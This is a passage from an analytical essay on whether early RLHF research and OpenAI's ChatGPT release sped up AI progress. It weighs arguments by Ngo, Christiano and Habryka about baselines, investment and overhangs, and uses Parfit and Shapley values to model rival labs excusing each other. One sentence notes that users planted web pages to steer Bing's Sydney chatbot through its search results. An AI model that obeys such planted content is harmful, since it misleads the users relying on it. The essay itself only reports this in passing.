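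Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, disputes the benefit on historical grounds. Christiano, Irving and Jan Leike, who later took over the OpenAI team, justified RLHF as a step towards better ways of supervising AI. Ngo (2026) writes in *What just happened?* that, to a first approximation, the next step never came. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research of this kind at OpenAI, and says neither got very far. He also sees little in the RLHF papers that a far-sighted researcher interested only in capabilities would have done differently.

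In the discussion of Ngo's essay, Sam Marks, who leads research on supervising advanced AI at Anthropic, defended studying human feedback before debate. He argued that if researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have told whether the debating helped or whether the model had just benefited from human ratings. Another participant pointed out that Yudkowsky, usually a severe critic of such work, had praised OpenAI's later paper on summarising text because the researchers expected the method to fail if pushed too far and measured how far it could go. That measurement is a safety finding, though a company might have made it just because its product got worse.

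The commenter and Christiano also disagreed about how to estimate the harm. Christiano expected safety research to contribute only a small part of capabilities progress, since safety researchers are few and mostly not trying to speed anything up. The commenter objected that the machine learning field is much larger but most of it isn't trying to build AGI either, and that capabilities progress is easier than alignment progress. Christiano answered that if capabilities progress is easy, it is easy for everyone, so the safety researchers' share need not rise. That is right in general, but a few people who find the right problem can still contribute far more than their share of the field. Christiano allowed that the details of a particular case could overturn his expectation.

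### Did the defenders switch baselines?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a different complaint in a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He said he had been telling people for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI products, and they had disagreed. As he recalls, they did not argue that others would do the work anyway. They could hardly have argued that, because they were also saying that their work made a real difference and might well not happen without them.

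The position Habryka describes is consistent. Those defenders assumed that nobody else would do the work, claimed its full safety benefit and denied that it had much commercial effect. But if ChatGPT later convinced them that RLHF was commercially important, they could not consistently reply that someone else would have developed it anyway and still claim the full safety benefit.

Habryka recalled that Christiano, too, had doubted RLHF would matter much commercially, on the reasoning that if it did, more people interested in capabilities would already have been working on it. Habryka added that he might be misremembering the details. Christiano replied that he had never thought RLHF would go undeveloped. He said it was "definitely going to be done sooner or later", and that OpenAI's researchers did it before it had much commercial importance. Others would have done it once it mattered, he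 argued, but starting early let people begin the next stage of research in the meantime. He thought it also pushed the field towards a cleaner method, with a reward that developers could change, instead of improvised fixes.

Christiano can claim both a large safety benefit and a small acceleration against this single baseline. Suppose that without the early research, RLHF would have arrived two years later, and that no company could have sold a product that needed it before then. In that case, the research gave safety researchers two extra years to work with RLHF but did not help companies sell products any sooner.

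This defence requires that somebody else was ready with RLHF by the time it became commercially useful, and that safety researchers could use the time they gained. Christiano himself raised a serious doubt about the second condition. He found one argument against the work's impact most compelling: most of the research meant to follow RLHF did not work well with GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, and seemed to start working only later, so researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on approaches better suited to small models. He had expected debate and similar methods to produce interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller members of the GPT-3 family, but now thinks he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude.

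If the next stage had to wait for larger models, starting early on RLHF did little to bring that stage forward. The early work would still have had some benefits, including engineering experience and the discovery that the next stage didn't yet work. RLHF's greater flexibility might be another, if others would have settled for a cruder method. But Habryka named that flexibility as a reason for RLHF's commercial success, since it lets developers control what a chatbot says in fine detail. Anyone who credits the early researchers with this flexibility should also count how companies used it.

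### Who else was close to developing it?

Habryka doubted the remaining condition, that somebody else would have had RLHF ready in time. He said that no other capabilities-focused laboratory had built its own RLHF system in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap was actually closer to two and a half years, from mid-2020 to November 2022, which strengthens his point. He excluded Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees, because many of the same people worked there.

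Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would "pretty obviously" have done RLHF or something equally good without the earlier research, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after seeing GPT-3 succeed. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety himself and might have avoided RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted that, because Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka said he would be more convinced by examples of teams at other organisations with no close connection to Christiano.

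The following description draws on Christiano's account and on Ngo's history of the field, which supplies many of the details about who was doing this kind of work.

| Period | Organisation | Work using human feedback | Connection with safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | Games and simulated robots | Christiano and other safety researchers led it |
| 2018–2020 | OpenAI | Language models | Irving and then Christiano led the team |
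| 2019 | DeepMind | Characters in virtual worlds that follow instructions | Leike, Miljan Martic and Ngo worked on it in the safety team, and a larger group later did similar work |
| 2021 | OpenAI | WebGPT, a model that searches the web | Schulman worked on it with several researchers motivated by alignment |
| 2021–2022 | Anthropic | A "helpful and harmless" assistant | Former OpenAI employees founded the company |
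| 2022 | DeepMind | Sparrow, a chatbot | Irving led it after moving from OpenAI |

The larger DeepMind group comes closest to an independent team, but it followed the safety team in the same company. Not everyone else at DeepMind was about to try RLHF with chatbots, either. Ngo quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, as saying he had not expected Sparrow's approach to work because it "seemed too easy". If the leader of a laboratory famous for reinforcement learning had doubts, the commercial value of RLHF was probably not obvious to everyone.

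There is some evidence that others were nearer. People had discussed the basic idea, rewarding an AI system according to human approval, long before 2017. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a note on a website for MIT Media Lab alumni, mentions that the writer's former labmates had used reinforcement learning in a similar set-up. The writer thought that even people interested only in capabilities should pay attention to InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with RLHF, because it performed as well as a model with about 100 times as many parameters. Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts in training, and a model with fewer of them is cheaper to run. A saving of that size would have given any company a reason to copy the method.

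Companies adopted RLHF quickly after InstructGPT, but by then they had a published method to copy, so their speed is weak evidence of how soon they would have developed it without OpenAI's papers. The lack of independent teams before InstructGPT is also weak evidence, since other groups may have stayed out because OpenAI was already doing the work. In Lewis's terms, we have to imagine history without the OpenAI research and consider how those groups would have responded. Their response might have taken one year or several, and neither side offered a dated estimate.

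The answer also depends on how many people the counterfactual removes. If Christiano alone had stayed away from OpenAI, Amodei would still have been interested in human feedback, and Irving might still have started his language team in 2018, so the lead time from Christiano's own involvement could be short. If the whole safety community had stayed away, the table would lose nearly every row, and RLHF might have arrived years later. In his defence, Christiano's guess of a few days concerns his own involvement, but the benefits he describes come from early RLHF research as a whole. Comparing the two would measure the harm against a baseline that removes only Christiano and the benefits against one that removes the whole group. A fair comparison requires estimating either how much the whole group accelerated AI or how much of the benefit would have disappeared without Christiano.

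### Does early progress slow later progress?

Christiano also offered a defence that applies even if RLHF brought commercial progress forward. He argued that slower progress now means more abrupt progress later, because of an overhang. He extended this argument to spending, saying he would prefer the first transformative system to cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, since developers already spending heavily have less room to increase their spending suddenly. He thought these effects would cancel most of the benefit of avoiding RLHF.

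If later progress catches up completely, powerful AI arrives on the same date with or without early RLHF, so early RLHF causes no acceleration. But the latecomers who catch up on capabilities would presumably have developed RLHF too, since it makes their products better. Safety researchers could then have studied it, and the only benefit of having it early would be what they had learned in the meantime. Serial progress could keep its value, but newcomers might quickly match any work that can be done in parallel. Christiano's admission that the next stage mostly failed at GPT-3's scale suggests that safety researchers made little serial progress.

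In *What just happened?*, Ngo objects to the defence itself. Progress takes time, so he expects that doing something earlier will usually let people do more later. The early gain can disappear only if something else, such as a shortage of chips, holds later progress back. Yet safety researchers used the same argument to defend faster algorithms, larger investments and greater public awareness of AI, each time assuming that some other limit would remain. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the limit is always whatever safety researchers have not yet decided to speed up.

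Chips were the most credible limit, but Ngo thinks this argument has weakened too. Successful AI products have attracted enormous investment in data centres and chip production, so hardware supply responds to demand. He adds that many safety researchers now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without more chips. If that happens, a chip shortage will not prevent the effects of earlier progress.

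One commenter replied that Ngo had misunderstood the argument. Its supporters, the commenter said, had always accepted that early progress would bring powerful AI sooner. They claimed that progress would be slower at any given level of capability, because AI would reach that level when there were fewer chips. A software-only singularity would also be slower on less hardware. The commenter had not worked through the details, and admitted that the argument could fail if impressive products led people to build more hardware. Another participant replied that the fastest improvement now seemed likely to coincide with the steepest growth in hardware investment, so efforts to use up the overhang were timed about as badly as possible. Marks thought most of Christiano's other arguments held up well, but said that those about overhangs seemed "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

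The possibility that products lead to more hardware is especially awkward for a defence of RLHF, because RLHF's main spillover was supposed to come through better products and the investment they attract. If that investment pays for chip factories, the early work makes the later stock of hardware larger as well as using up the existing stock. A defender could answer that the factories would have been built whenever the race began, and faster if it had begun later. One participant in the discussion of Ngo's essay argued this but wanted to see it quantified.

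Suppose, for illustration, that without early RLHF, AI systems become similar enough to dangerous ones to be very informative for safety research in 2032, and dangerous systems arrive in 2034. With early RLHF, those dates are 2030 and 2033. Safety researchers lose two years before the informative systems exist but gain one year of working with them. The trade is good for safety if one year with those systems is worth more than two years without them. Christiano would probably accept it, because he expects the great majority of effective safety work to happen late.

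But the more he relies on that expectation, the less he can claim for safety research done with RLHF in the quiet years. The gain in the example comes entirely from changing the speed of AI progress, so a commercial project with no safety content could have achieved it equally well. To credit early RLHF research as safety work, a defender would have to name something researchers learned from it that others would not have discovered by the time the more informative systems arrived.

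## Case: the release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free chatbot on 30 November 2022. By January it had about 100 million monthly users, according to UBS analysts, who could not recall a consumer internet app growing faster. Habryka and Christiano argued about how much the release sped up AI in the same discussion as their argument about RLHF. Each gave an estimate in weeks and explained part of the reasoning behind it, so readers can check where their assumptions differ and which baseline each used.

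### From dollars to weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities research, because it set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano found this "totally unreasonable" and asked how much was invested in total. For 2023, Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to start-ups and other new organisations and the rest spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining AI investment so broadly. An extra $10 billion would raise Habryka's total by 2–5%, and Christiano was "probably happy to agree" to that.

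Another commenter thought the total was far too high. If a large technology company invested $50 billion a year in AI, paid salaries of $300,000 and spent two dollars on equipment for every dollar of pay, about 55,000 of its 100,000 to 200,000 employees would be working on AI. The commenter guessed that the major companies together were investing about $50 billion. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new organisations brings the total to $150 billion, which makes the extra $10 billion a rise of nearly 7%.

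Christiano guessed that 2–5% more investment would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He didn't show his calculation. If progress were proportional to spending, a year with 5% more money would produce 5% more progress, or about 2.6 weeks' worth. His estimate of less than a week therefore implies that 5% more money speeds up progress by less than about 2%. That is plausible if skilled researchers are scarce or if each extra dollar buys less progress than the last, and Christiano mentioned both.

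He also said the answer depends on how fast investment is growing. If spending doubles every year, a lasting 5% increase means the field reaches each level of spending 3.7 weeks early, and a 2% increase means 1.5 weeks. If spending grows by only 50% a year, the 5% increase puts the field more than six weeks ahead. These are leads in spending, and the lead in progress would be shorter if researchers were limited by more than money.

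Christiano estimated that, overall, AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks. He expected much of the new money to go directly into building AGI, so he thought each dollar would speed up AGI three to five times as much as a dollar of ordinary AI investment. Applying that multiplier to Christiano's one to two weeks gives three to ten weeks. The other five or six weeks must come from two further effects that Habryka mentioned but did not quantify: a small chance that ChatGPT had made an enormous difference to the race between companies, and the tendency of investment to attract more investment. They therefore roughly agreed on the amount of money but disagreed about its effect.

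### Whether one product could have had such a large effect

Before they agreed on the $10 billion, Christiano objected that many other things also affected AI investment, including decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to fund OpenAI and the release of GPT-3. He thought that if each had as large an effect as Habryka claimed for ChatGPT, the effects would add up to far more than the variation that needed explaining.

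Habryka replied that investment varies by perhaps 50% between years, depending on market conditions and which products take off, and guessed that products account for half of this variation. A quarter of $200–500 billion in investment is $50–125 billion, so ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of the variation due to products. He thought this was about right for the most successful AI product so far.

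Christiano then pointed out a mistake in this way of adding, which had made Habryka's claim look bolder than it was. When independent factors push investment up or down, their variances add, but the sizes of their effects do not. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far a quantity typically is from its average. A factor that moves investment by $10 billion in either direction has a variance of 100, in billions of dollars squared. A hundred such factors have a combined variance of 10,000, which is a standard deviation of only $100 billion, because many of the pushes cancel out. Adding the effects directly would have left room for only ten factors of that size within the same $100 billion.

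Habryka accepted the correction, which helps his case considerably. If his 50% is a standard deviation, it equals $100–250 billion, for a variance of 10,000 to 62,500 in squared billions of dollars. Half of that variance is 5,000 to 31,250, and a $10 billion effect from ChatGPT needs to account for only 100 of it, or between 0.3% and 2%. These percentages are rough because the factors are not independent, since ChatGPT built on GPT-3. The calculation makes a $10 billion effect plausible, but it doesn't establish whether another product would soon have had the same effect.

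### Three baselines

Christiano thought that replaceability required "a huge correction". In his view, ChatGPT had such an impact because people had badly underestimated language models, and they would have discovered their mistake anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about three and a half months after ChatGPT. He therefore proposed counting how many dollars of investment ChatGPT moved forward and by how long.

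Suppose that without ChatGPT, GPT-4 would have attracted the same $10 billion 3.5 months later. ChatGPT then moved that investment forward by 35 billion dollar-months. If the whole sector invests $350 billion a year, this is equivalent to moving a full year of investment forward by a tenth of a month, or about three days. If nothing similar would have appeared for three years, the same $10 billion gives 360 billion dollar-months, equivalent to moving the year's investment forward by about a month. Dollar-months are a crude measure because they leave out further effects of the early money, such as a rival's decision to start a project.

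The phrase "without ChatGPT" can therefore refer to several different worlds, and the estimates in the discussion do not all refer to the same one.

| Baseline | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| No ChatGPT and no replacement | $10 billion, and apparently 8–16 weeks | Accepts $10 billion if AI investment is defined broadly |
| ChatGPT without RLHF | At least half of the effect disappears | Little of the effect disappears |
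| No ChatGPT, but a similar product later | No estimate | 1–4 weeks |

Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks belongs in the last row because he asked what would happen if OpenAI "just hadn't done the ChatGPT release", and he expected GPT-4 to have much the same effect on public opinion. Habryka answered the same question but based his estimate on the full $10 billion and did not mention subtracting anything for a replacement. Different baselines may therefore explain part of the gap between their estimates. If Habryka agreed that GPT-4 would have started the same race in March, he would have to lower his estimate, even if he kept his multiplier.

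He might not agree. Christiano described a lasting difference between them: he tends to think fundamentals determine how a technology develops, while Habryka tends to think more depends on particular events. It is also hard to say who else would have released a similar product. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, one participant had heard that Anthropic already had a usable chatbot but held it back for fear of accelerating the race. If so, that chatbot could not have replaced ChatGPT unless Anthropic changed its mind about releasing it.

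### Would ChatGPT have succeeded without RLHF?

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had used supervised learning, training it to imitate examples of good dialogue. He mostly credited its success to its conversational format, its easy access and the public's surprise at how good language models had become. Habryka gave RLHF at least half the credit, which would be four to eight weeks of his estimate if the acceleration were proportional. He thought that with supervised learning it would have been much harder to produce good enough examples, and harder to stop the chatbot from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker.

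In *What just happened?*, Ngo sides with Habryka and cites OpenAI's InstructGPT results. He quotes the company's announcement that its labelers, who wrote and judged answers for it, preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo adds in brackets that the larger model had been "trained with supervised fine-tuning". If that were right, it would be strong evidence against Christiano, because supervised fine-tuning is the substitute he had in mind.

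The original paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), describes a different comparison. The researchers used requests written by labelers and requests that customers had sent to OpenAI's models. Labelers wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Labelers then ranked the models' answers, and the researchers used the rankings for RLHF. They produced models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and people judged the models' answers to the same kind of requests.

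Ngo's mistake probably comes from a graph that shows how often people preferred each model's answers to those of a 175-billion-parameter model with supervised training only. But when Ouyang and colleagues report that people preferred the small model to a much larger one, the larger one is the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which they list separately from the supervised model. The small model had therefore learned from both the examples and the rankings, and the large one from neither. The result shows that the two stages together were very effective, but not how much RLHF contributed.

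The same problem affects the comparison between models of equal size. People preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% (±3 points) of the time, but only 71% (±4 points) when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of the task. Prompting, which required no additional training, thus made up some of the difference. A test of Christiano's claim would compare two 175-billion-parameter models, one with both stages of training and one with only the supervised stage. Even then, the test would measure which answers people prefer, and one would still have to guess how that affects the number of users or the amount of investment.

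Ngo also mentions an objection from the AI researcher Beth Barnes that the models were probably overfitted to the labelers, meaning they had learned to please the kind of people who then judged them. He first wrote that this did not change his point much, but when a commenter asked why, he conceded that overfitting could plausibly bring the hundredfold advantage in size "a long way down". He said his main complaint was that Christiano had published a paper showing enormous effects from RLHF and then left it out of his defence. The omission is a reason to distrust Christiano's argument, but it isn't evidence of how well a supervised ChatGPT would have done.

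OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 allow a closer comparison, because the first used supervised training and the second, released a few days before ChatGPT, used RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. Others noted that text-davinci-002 also seems to have depended on human feedback, by learning from answers that human reviewers rated highly, and that the two models may have had different training data. One commenter, who had been unimpressed by text-davinci-002 in small tests of whether it could pass for a human, found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on its release day. Another guessed that RLHF improves a model's good answers only a little but does much more to prevent bad ones. Since companies worry about bad answers when deciding whether to release a product, RLHF could be commercially important even if the average answer hardly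 improved.

Habryka thought that Microsoft had accidentally tested this. In February 2023, the company added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot became known as Sydney and often gave hostile or bizarre replies. Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Microsoft had tried the next best method and ended up with an "economically unviable" product. He predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix the problem. Ngo also uses Sydney as evidence, but treats it as a fact that Microsoft didn't use RLHF.

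A commenter objected that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, and credited Branwen with the same view. Sydney often repeated itself, but text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, even though they also lacked RLHF. Habryka accepted that poor data was a plausible explanation, but he was sceptical and suggested a bet. Sydney could also search the web, and some users tried to influence what it said by planting pages in its search results. ChatGPT did not have that weakness at the time. Given these differences, Sydney shows at most that a chatbot without RLHF can go badly wrong, and it is weak evidence about what OpenAI could have achieved with careful supervised training.

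CharacterAI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, is a weak example on the other side. One commenter noted that people seemed impressed by it and that it appeared to rely mostly on prompts and on training with role-play dialogues, but added that its models might also have had RLHF. None of this evidence is good enough to choose between Habryka's "at least half" and Christiano's much smaller share.

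### What safety gained from earlier attention

ChatGPT also made many more people aware of AI, including some who went on to work on safety or regulation. If GPT-4 would have had the same effect in March 2023, ChatGPT brought that attention forward by about 15 weeks. On Christiano's estimate, it also brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. The period of public attention before powerful AI would then be about 11 to 14 weeks longer, and the earlier period, when hardly anyone was paying attention, would be about 15 weeks shorter.

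The same subtraction does not work with Habryka's estimate of eight to sixteen weeks. It would give a result between seven weeks gained and one week lost, but the 15 weeks of earlier public attention assume that GPT-4 would have replaced ChatGPT, while Habryka's estimate seems to assume no replacement. Without a replacement, public attention would also have come much later, so ChatGPT would deserve credit for more than 15 weeks of it. Defenders of the release make the opposite mistake if they credit ChatGPT with everyone it brought into AI safety but argue that GPT-4 would soon have attracted the investors anyway.

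Neither Habryka nor Christiano estimated how much the earlier attention was worth, and it could help or hinder regulation. A commenter suggested that a series of startling products could make the public more willing to support regulation. Google and Microsoft might welcome rules that they could afford to follow but smaller competitors could not. Habryka thought regulation would be much harder once both companies were fully committed to AI, and he said the growing number of companies in the race worried him more than the lost weeks.

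In the discussion of *What just happened?*, a participant doubted the value of early warnings, arguing that safety-minded people who help companies reach alarming incidents sooner shorten the quiet period beforehand without gaining time afterwards. This argument holds when attention and capabilities move forward together. ChatGPT may be an exception, because it showed the public what existing models could already do. If Christiano's figures are right, the release brought attention forward several times as much as it brought powerful AI forward.

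In August 2026, Ngo called the launch "one of the most acceleratory events in the history of AI" and cited a figure that AI investment made up 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Investment on that scale is much larger than the sums Habryka and Christiano discussed. It is consistent with both Habryka's expectation that investment would attract more investment and Christiano's view that the technology was going to attract the money with or without one particular product. Ngo was not confident that accelerating AI had been bad for the world, because he did not trust himself to work out consequences on that scale.

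People who discussed his essay were also divided. One had expected OpenAI to do more harm than good at the time it was founded, but had since become unsure, partly because of the overhang argument. Another had once found that argument extremely convincing, but now thought that delaying the boom in language models by four years would not have made later progress much faster. A third pointed to the new people and organisations working seriously on alignment, but acknowledged that most of the world still did not take the problem seriously.

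Another participant considered what would have happened if everyone in the alignment community had refused to work at AI companies or advance capabilities. They estimated that the community had accelerated AI by at most two to four years. This is far more than either estimate for ChatGPT, but it does not contradict them, because its baseline changes the behavior of the whole community.

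## Case: laboratories that each said another would do it anyway

Rival laboratories can each justify releasing a risky product by saying that another would have released it anyway. In *What just happened?*, Ngo claims that safety-motivated researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were in this position. He expects that the people who launched ChatGPT told themselves someone else would do it if they didn't. But the most likely "someone else" was another group of researchers who also described themselves as motivated by alignment and, in his account, were making the same excuse. Ngo calls this "a colossal coordination failure".

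### How well the record supports the claim

Ngo worked at OpenAI at the time, but he is partly guessing, since he says he doesn't clearly remember whether or how the ChatGPT team defended the launch in terms of safety. When a reader asked if he meant that safety researchers were using each other as the excuse, he confirmed it. His best example was how deeply safety researchers were involved in all three ChatGPT-like systems that companies developed in 2022. Their involvement is well documented, but it doesn't show how they justified their work.

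OpenAI gave a different reason in public. When it announced ChatGPT, it said it was launching the system to learn from users' feedback, and described the launch as the latest step in a gradual release of safer and more useful systems. OpenAI came closer to the excuse in its 2018 charter, where it argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI would affect society. It also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, which is one way for rivals to avoid using each other as an excuse. But its example of "close" was a better-than-even chance of success within two years, so the promise did not cover an early chatbot.

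In *Empire of AI*, which Ngo quotes, the journalist Karen Hao reports that OpenAI repeatedly justified itself on the assumption that AGI was inevitable. She disagrees, and thinks that only OpenAI could have started the race to build enormous language models. Ngo considers this an exaggeration, because computing power was getting cheaper for everyone.

The excuse would have been hard to defend at DeepMind a few years earlier. Ngo, who worked there from 2018 to 2020, recalls that the few people thinking seriously about AGI expected it to need a body, at least a simulated one. The company paid little attention to OpenAI's first two GPT models. According to Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quotes, this changed when Irving, a safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI. Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2, and although he couldn't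 reveal this, he urged his new colleagues to do more. In 2020, he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, which helped make DeepMind a rival that OpenAI could later point to.

People at DeepMind had other reasons for this work. Some argued that safety research needed larger models, and others argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than agents trained purely by reinforcement learning. Ngo doubts that the second group were sincere, because alignment researchers at all three companies later added reinforcement learning to their language models. This is fairly weak evidence, since someone can consistently prefer a language model with some reinforcement learning to an agent trained only by reinforcement learning.

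Anthropic has stated the excuse most openly. The constitution it published for its Claude models in 2026 describes its strategy as a bet that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. Yet Anthropic also did the most to resist the excuse in 2022. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it confirmed that it had held back the first version of Claude, a chatbot it trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research. Ngo credits the company for this. DeepMind had also described its chatbot Sparrow as a research model and had not released it to the public.

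The two most likely rivals therefore had working chatbots when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but both were holding them back. Anyone at OpenAI who thought that another lab *could* launch a chatbot was right, but there is much less evidence that one was about to. Waiting may have hurt Anthropic. One participant in the discussion of Ngo's essay thought that if Anthropic had launched first, Claude might now be the chatbot that everybody's grandmother uses, and the company would have more influence over the public.

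Some details of this history are unreliable. Ngo originally wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size, data and computing power. He withdrew the claim after commenters produced evidence that OpenAI had delayed publication by about six months. Mallaby lists Christiano among the people who favoured aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. Safety researchers at these companies did not all want the same thing, so a shared excuse can't explain everything they did, though it may explain some of it. It would be a bad excuse whether or not the people who used it were sincere.

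### Two laboratories that would replace each other

Imagine two laboratories, North and South. Each has a chatbot ready, and launching either one will start a commercial race that does 6 units of harm. A second launch does no further harm. If either laboratory holds back, the other will launch on the same day.

Neither laboratory makes any difference against an individual baseline, because without North's launch, South's would have started the same race, and vice versa. Together they cause the race when compared with the group baseline, in which neither launches and there is no race. Their individual effects add up to 0, while their joint effect is 6. These results are consistent because the calculation for each laboratory assumed that the other would still launch.

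This example assumes that South would launch if North held back. Suppose instead that South is preparing to launch only because it expects North to. If North publicly held back, South would too, and North's decision would make the full difference of 6. The two cases can look identical to North, since a rival is getting ready in both. But an individual baseline lets everyone else respond to the change, so North needs to know what South would do *if North stopped*. When each laboratory is going ahead because it expects the other to, "they would have done it anyway" may be false even when each is judged alone.

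Derek Parfit discussed harms like the race between North and South in chapter 3 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Philosophers call these harms overdetermined, meaning that each of two or more acts was enough to cause them. In Parfit's example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. The victim would still have died if one of them had not fired, so neither gunman made a difference. If only the effects of each separate act mattered, neither would have done wrong.

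Parfit thought this way of judging acts was a mistake. In his view, an act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. Likewise, an act that helps nobody by itself may be what someone ought to do because it is one of a set of acts that together help people. To keep the set from including everybody, he counted only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. A passer-by is not one of the killers, because the two gunmen could have prevented the death even if the passer-by had acted no differently.

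By this standard, North and South together cause the race, and neither can excuse itself by pointing to the other. They also share the credit for any safety benefit they jointly produce. Someone who uses Parfit's principle to blame them for the harm can't judge their acts separately when counting the benefit.

Ben Eggleston (2003) objected in *Does Participation Matter?* that Parfit's chapter gives conflicting answers to that question. In another of Parfit's examples, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people can save them by standing on a platform that works a lift. A fifth person is ready to replace anyone who leaves, and one of the four could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. Parfit thought that this person should leave, because the miners will be saved either way. This judgment seems to depend only on the difference one person makes and to give no weight to taking part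 in a successful rescue. It is not obvious why taking part should count for so much when the group does harm.

A defender of Parfit could answer that the two verdicts are consistent if people first ask which combination of acts would be best and then do their part in it. In the rescue, the best combination has four people on the platform and one saving the other ten, and in the shooting, it has nobody firing. But this answer works less well when others refuse to do their part. If South is certain to launch, North's restraint prevents nothing, and it could do harm if North would have learned something useful by launching. Parfit's principle gives a reason to blame both laboratories, but it doesn't settle what one of them should do about a rival it can't influence.

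### Dividing the blame

One could try to avoid choosing between 0 and 6 by giving each laboratory a share. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a total among those who produced it. The participants join one at a time, and each one's share is the amount their arrival adds, averaged over every possible order.

With two laboratories there are two orders. If North comes first, its launch starts the race and adds 6, and South's launch adds nothing. If South comes first, North's launch adds nothing. North's Shapley value is therefore:

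½ × (6 − 0) + ½ × (6 − 6) = 3

South's is also 3, so each laboratory is assigned half the harm. The first bracket compares North launching alone with nobody launching. The second compares both launching with South launching alone. The Shapley value thus averages North's effects against two baselines, equally weighted. This isn't a baseline switch as long as one uses the same weights for the safety benefits.

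The shares add up to the whole harm, so they are suitable for dividing a bill or apportioning credit. They are a poor guide to action because the equal weights don't depend on what South is likely to do. North's share is 3 in either case, but holding back prevents no harm if South will launch regardless and all 6 units if South would follow North's example.

Parfit's miners example shows how choosing whichever action earns the largest share of the lives saved can go wrong. If the hundred lives are divided equally among the four rescuers, each is credited with 25, more than the ten that one of them could save elsewhere. A rescuer following this rule would stay on the platform, and the ten would die. A safety researcher could make the same mistake by joining a famous project with plenty of qualified applicants instead of a small one with none.

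### Adding the safety benefits

Now suppose the laboratories also learn safety lessons from their users. The lessons from one launch are worth 3 units of safety. Many lessons overlap, so the lessons from two launches are worth only 4. If South launches anyway, North's launch adds 1 unit of safety and no harm. Together, the two launches add 4 units of safety and 6 units of harm.

| How the effects are counted | Safety benefit | Harm | Net effect |
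|---|---|---|---|
| North alone, if South launches anyway | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Both laboratories together | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| North's Shapley value | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Critic's switch | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| Defender's switch | 4 | 0 | +4 |

The critic in the table judges benefits individually and harms as a group. They dismiss most of North's lessons because South would have learned them anyway, then blame North for the whole race. If the lessons overlapped completely, the benefit would be 0 and the critic would be back at the original dilemma. The defender does the reverse, crediting the laboratories with everything they learned but excusing each one for the race because the other would have raced anyway.

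A commenter on *What just happened?* accused people who think that speeding everything up makes it safer of "a kind of accounting fraud", in which only the good effects count as counterfactual. Someone replied that counterfactual accounting "cuts both ways", and that even a laboratory with no wish to race would have to keep up with the frontier to have any effect on safety. The reply may be right that influence requires keeping up, but any acceleration this causes should still be counted against the safety benefit.

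The first two rows of the table each use a single baseline, yet they have opposite signs because South can replace all of the harm from North's launch but only part of the benefit. North can use the first row to decide what to do if it can't influence South, and the two laboratories can use the second to decide what to agree on.

If both laboratories care only about the total, they should be able to agree to hold back. When South holds back, North does best by holding back too, since launching alone would have a net effect of 3 − 6 = −3. When South launches, North does best by launching, since this raises the total from −3 to −2. Two outcomes are therefore stable: both launch, for a total of −2, or both hold back, for a total of 0. Neither laboratory would want to break a promise to hold back if it trusted the other to keep its own. This would make Ngo's coordination failure especially embarrassing,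 because people with the same goal would have ended up with the worse outcome for lack of trust. But real companies also want customers and influence, and Anthropic's experience in 2022 suggests that the one that waits can lose both.

North may have no agreement and be unsure about South. Let q be the chance that South would launch on the same day if North held back. The expected net effect of North's launch is:

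q × 1 + (1 − q) × (3 − 6) = 4q − 3

This is positive only if q is above 0.75, so a vague feeling that somebody would probably do it is not enough. If South would instead launch months later, North also has to count the harm of starting the race early and the value of its early lessons.

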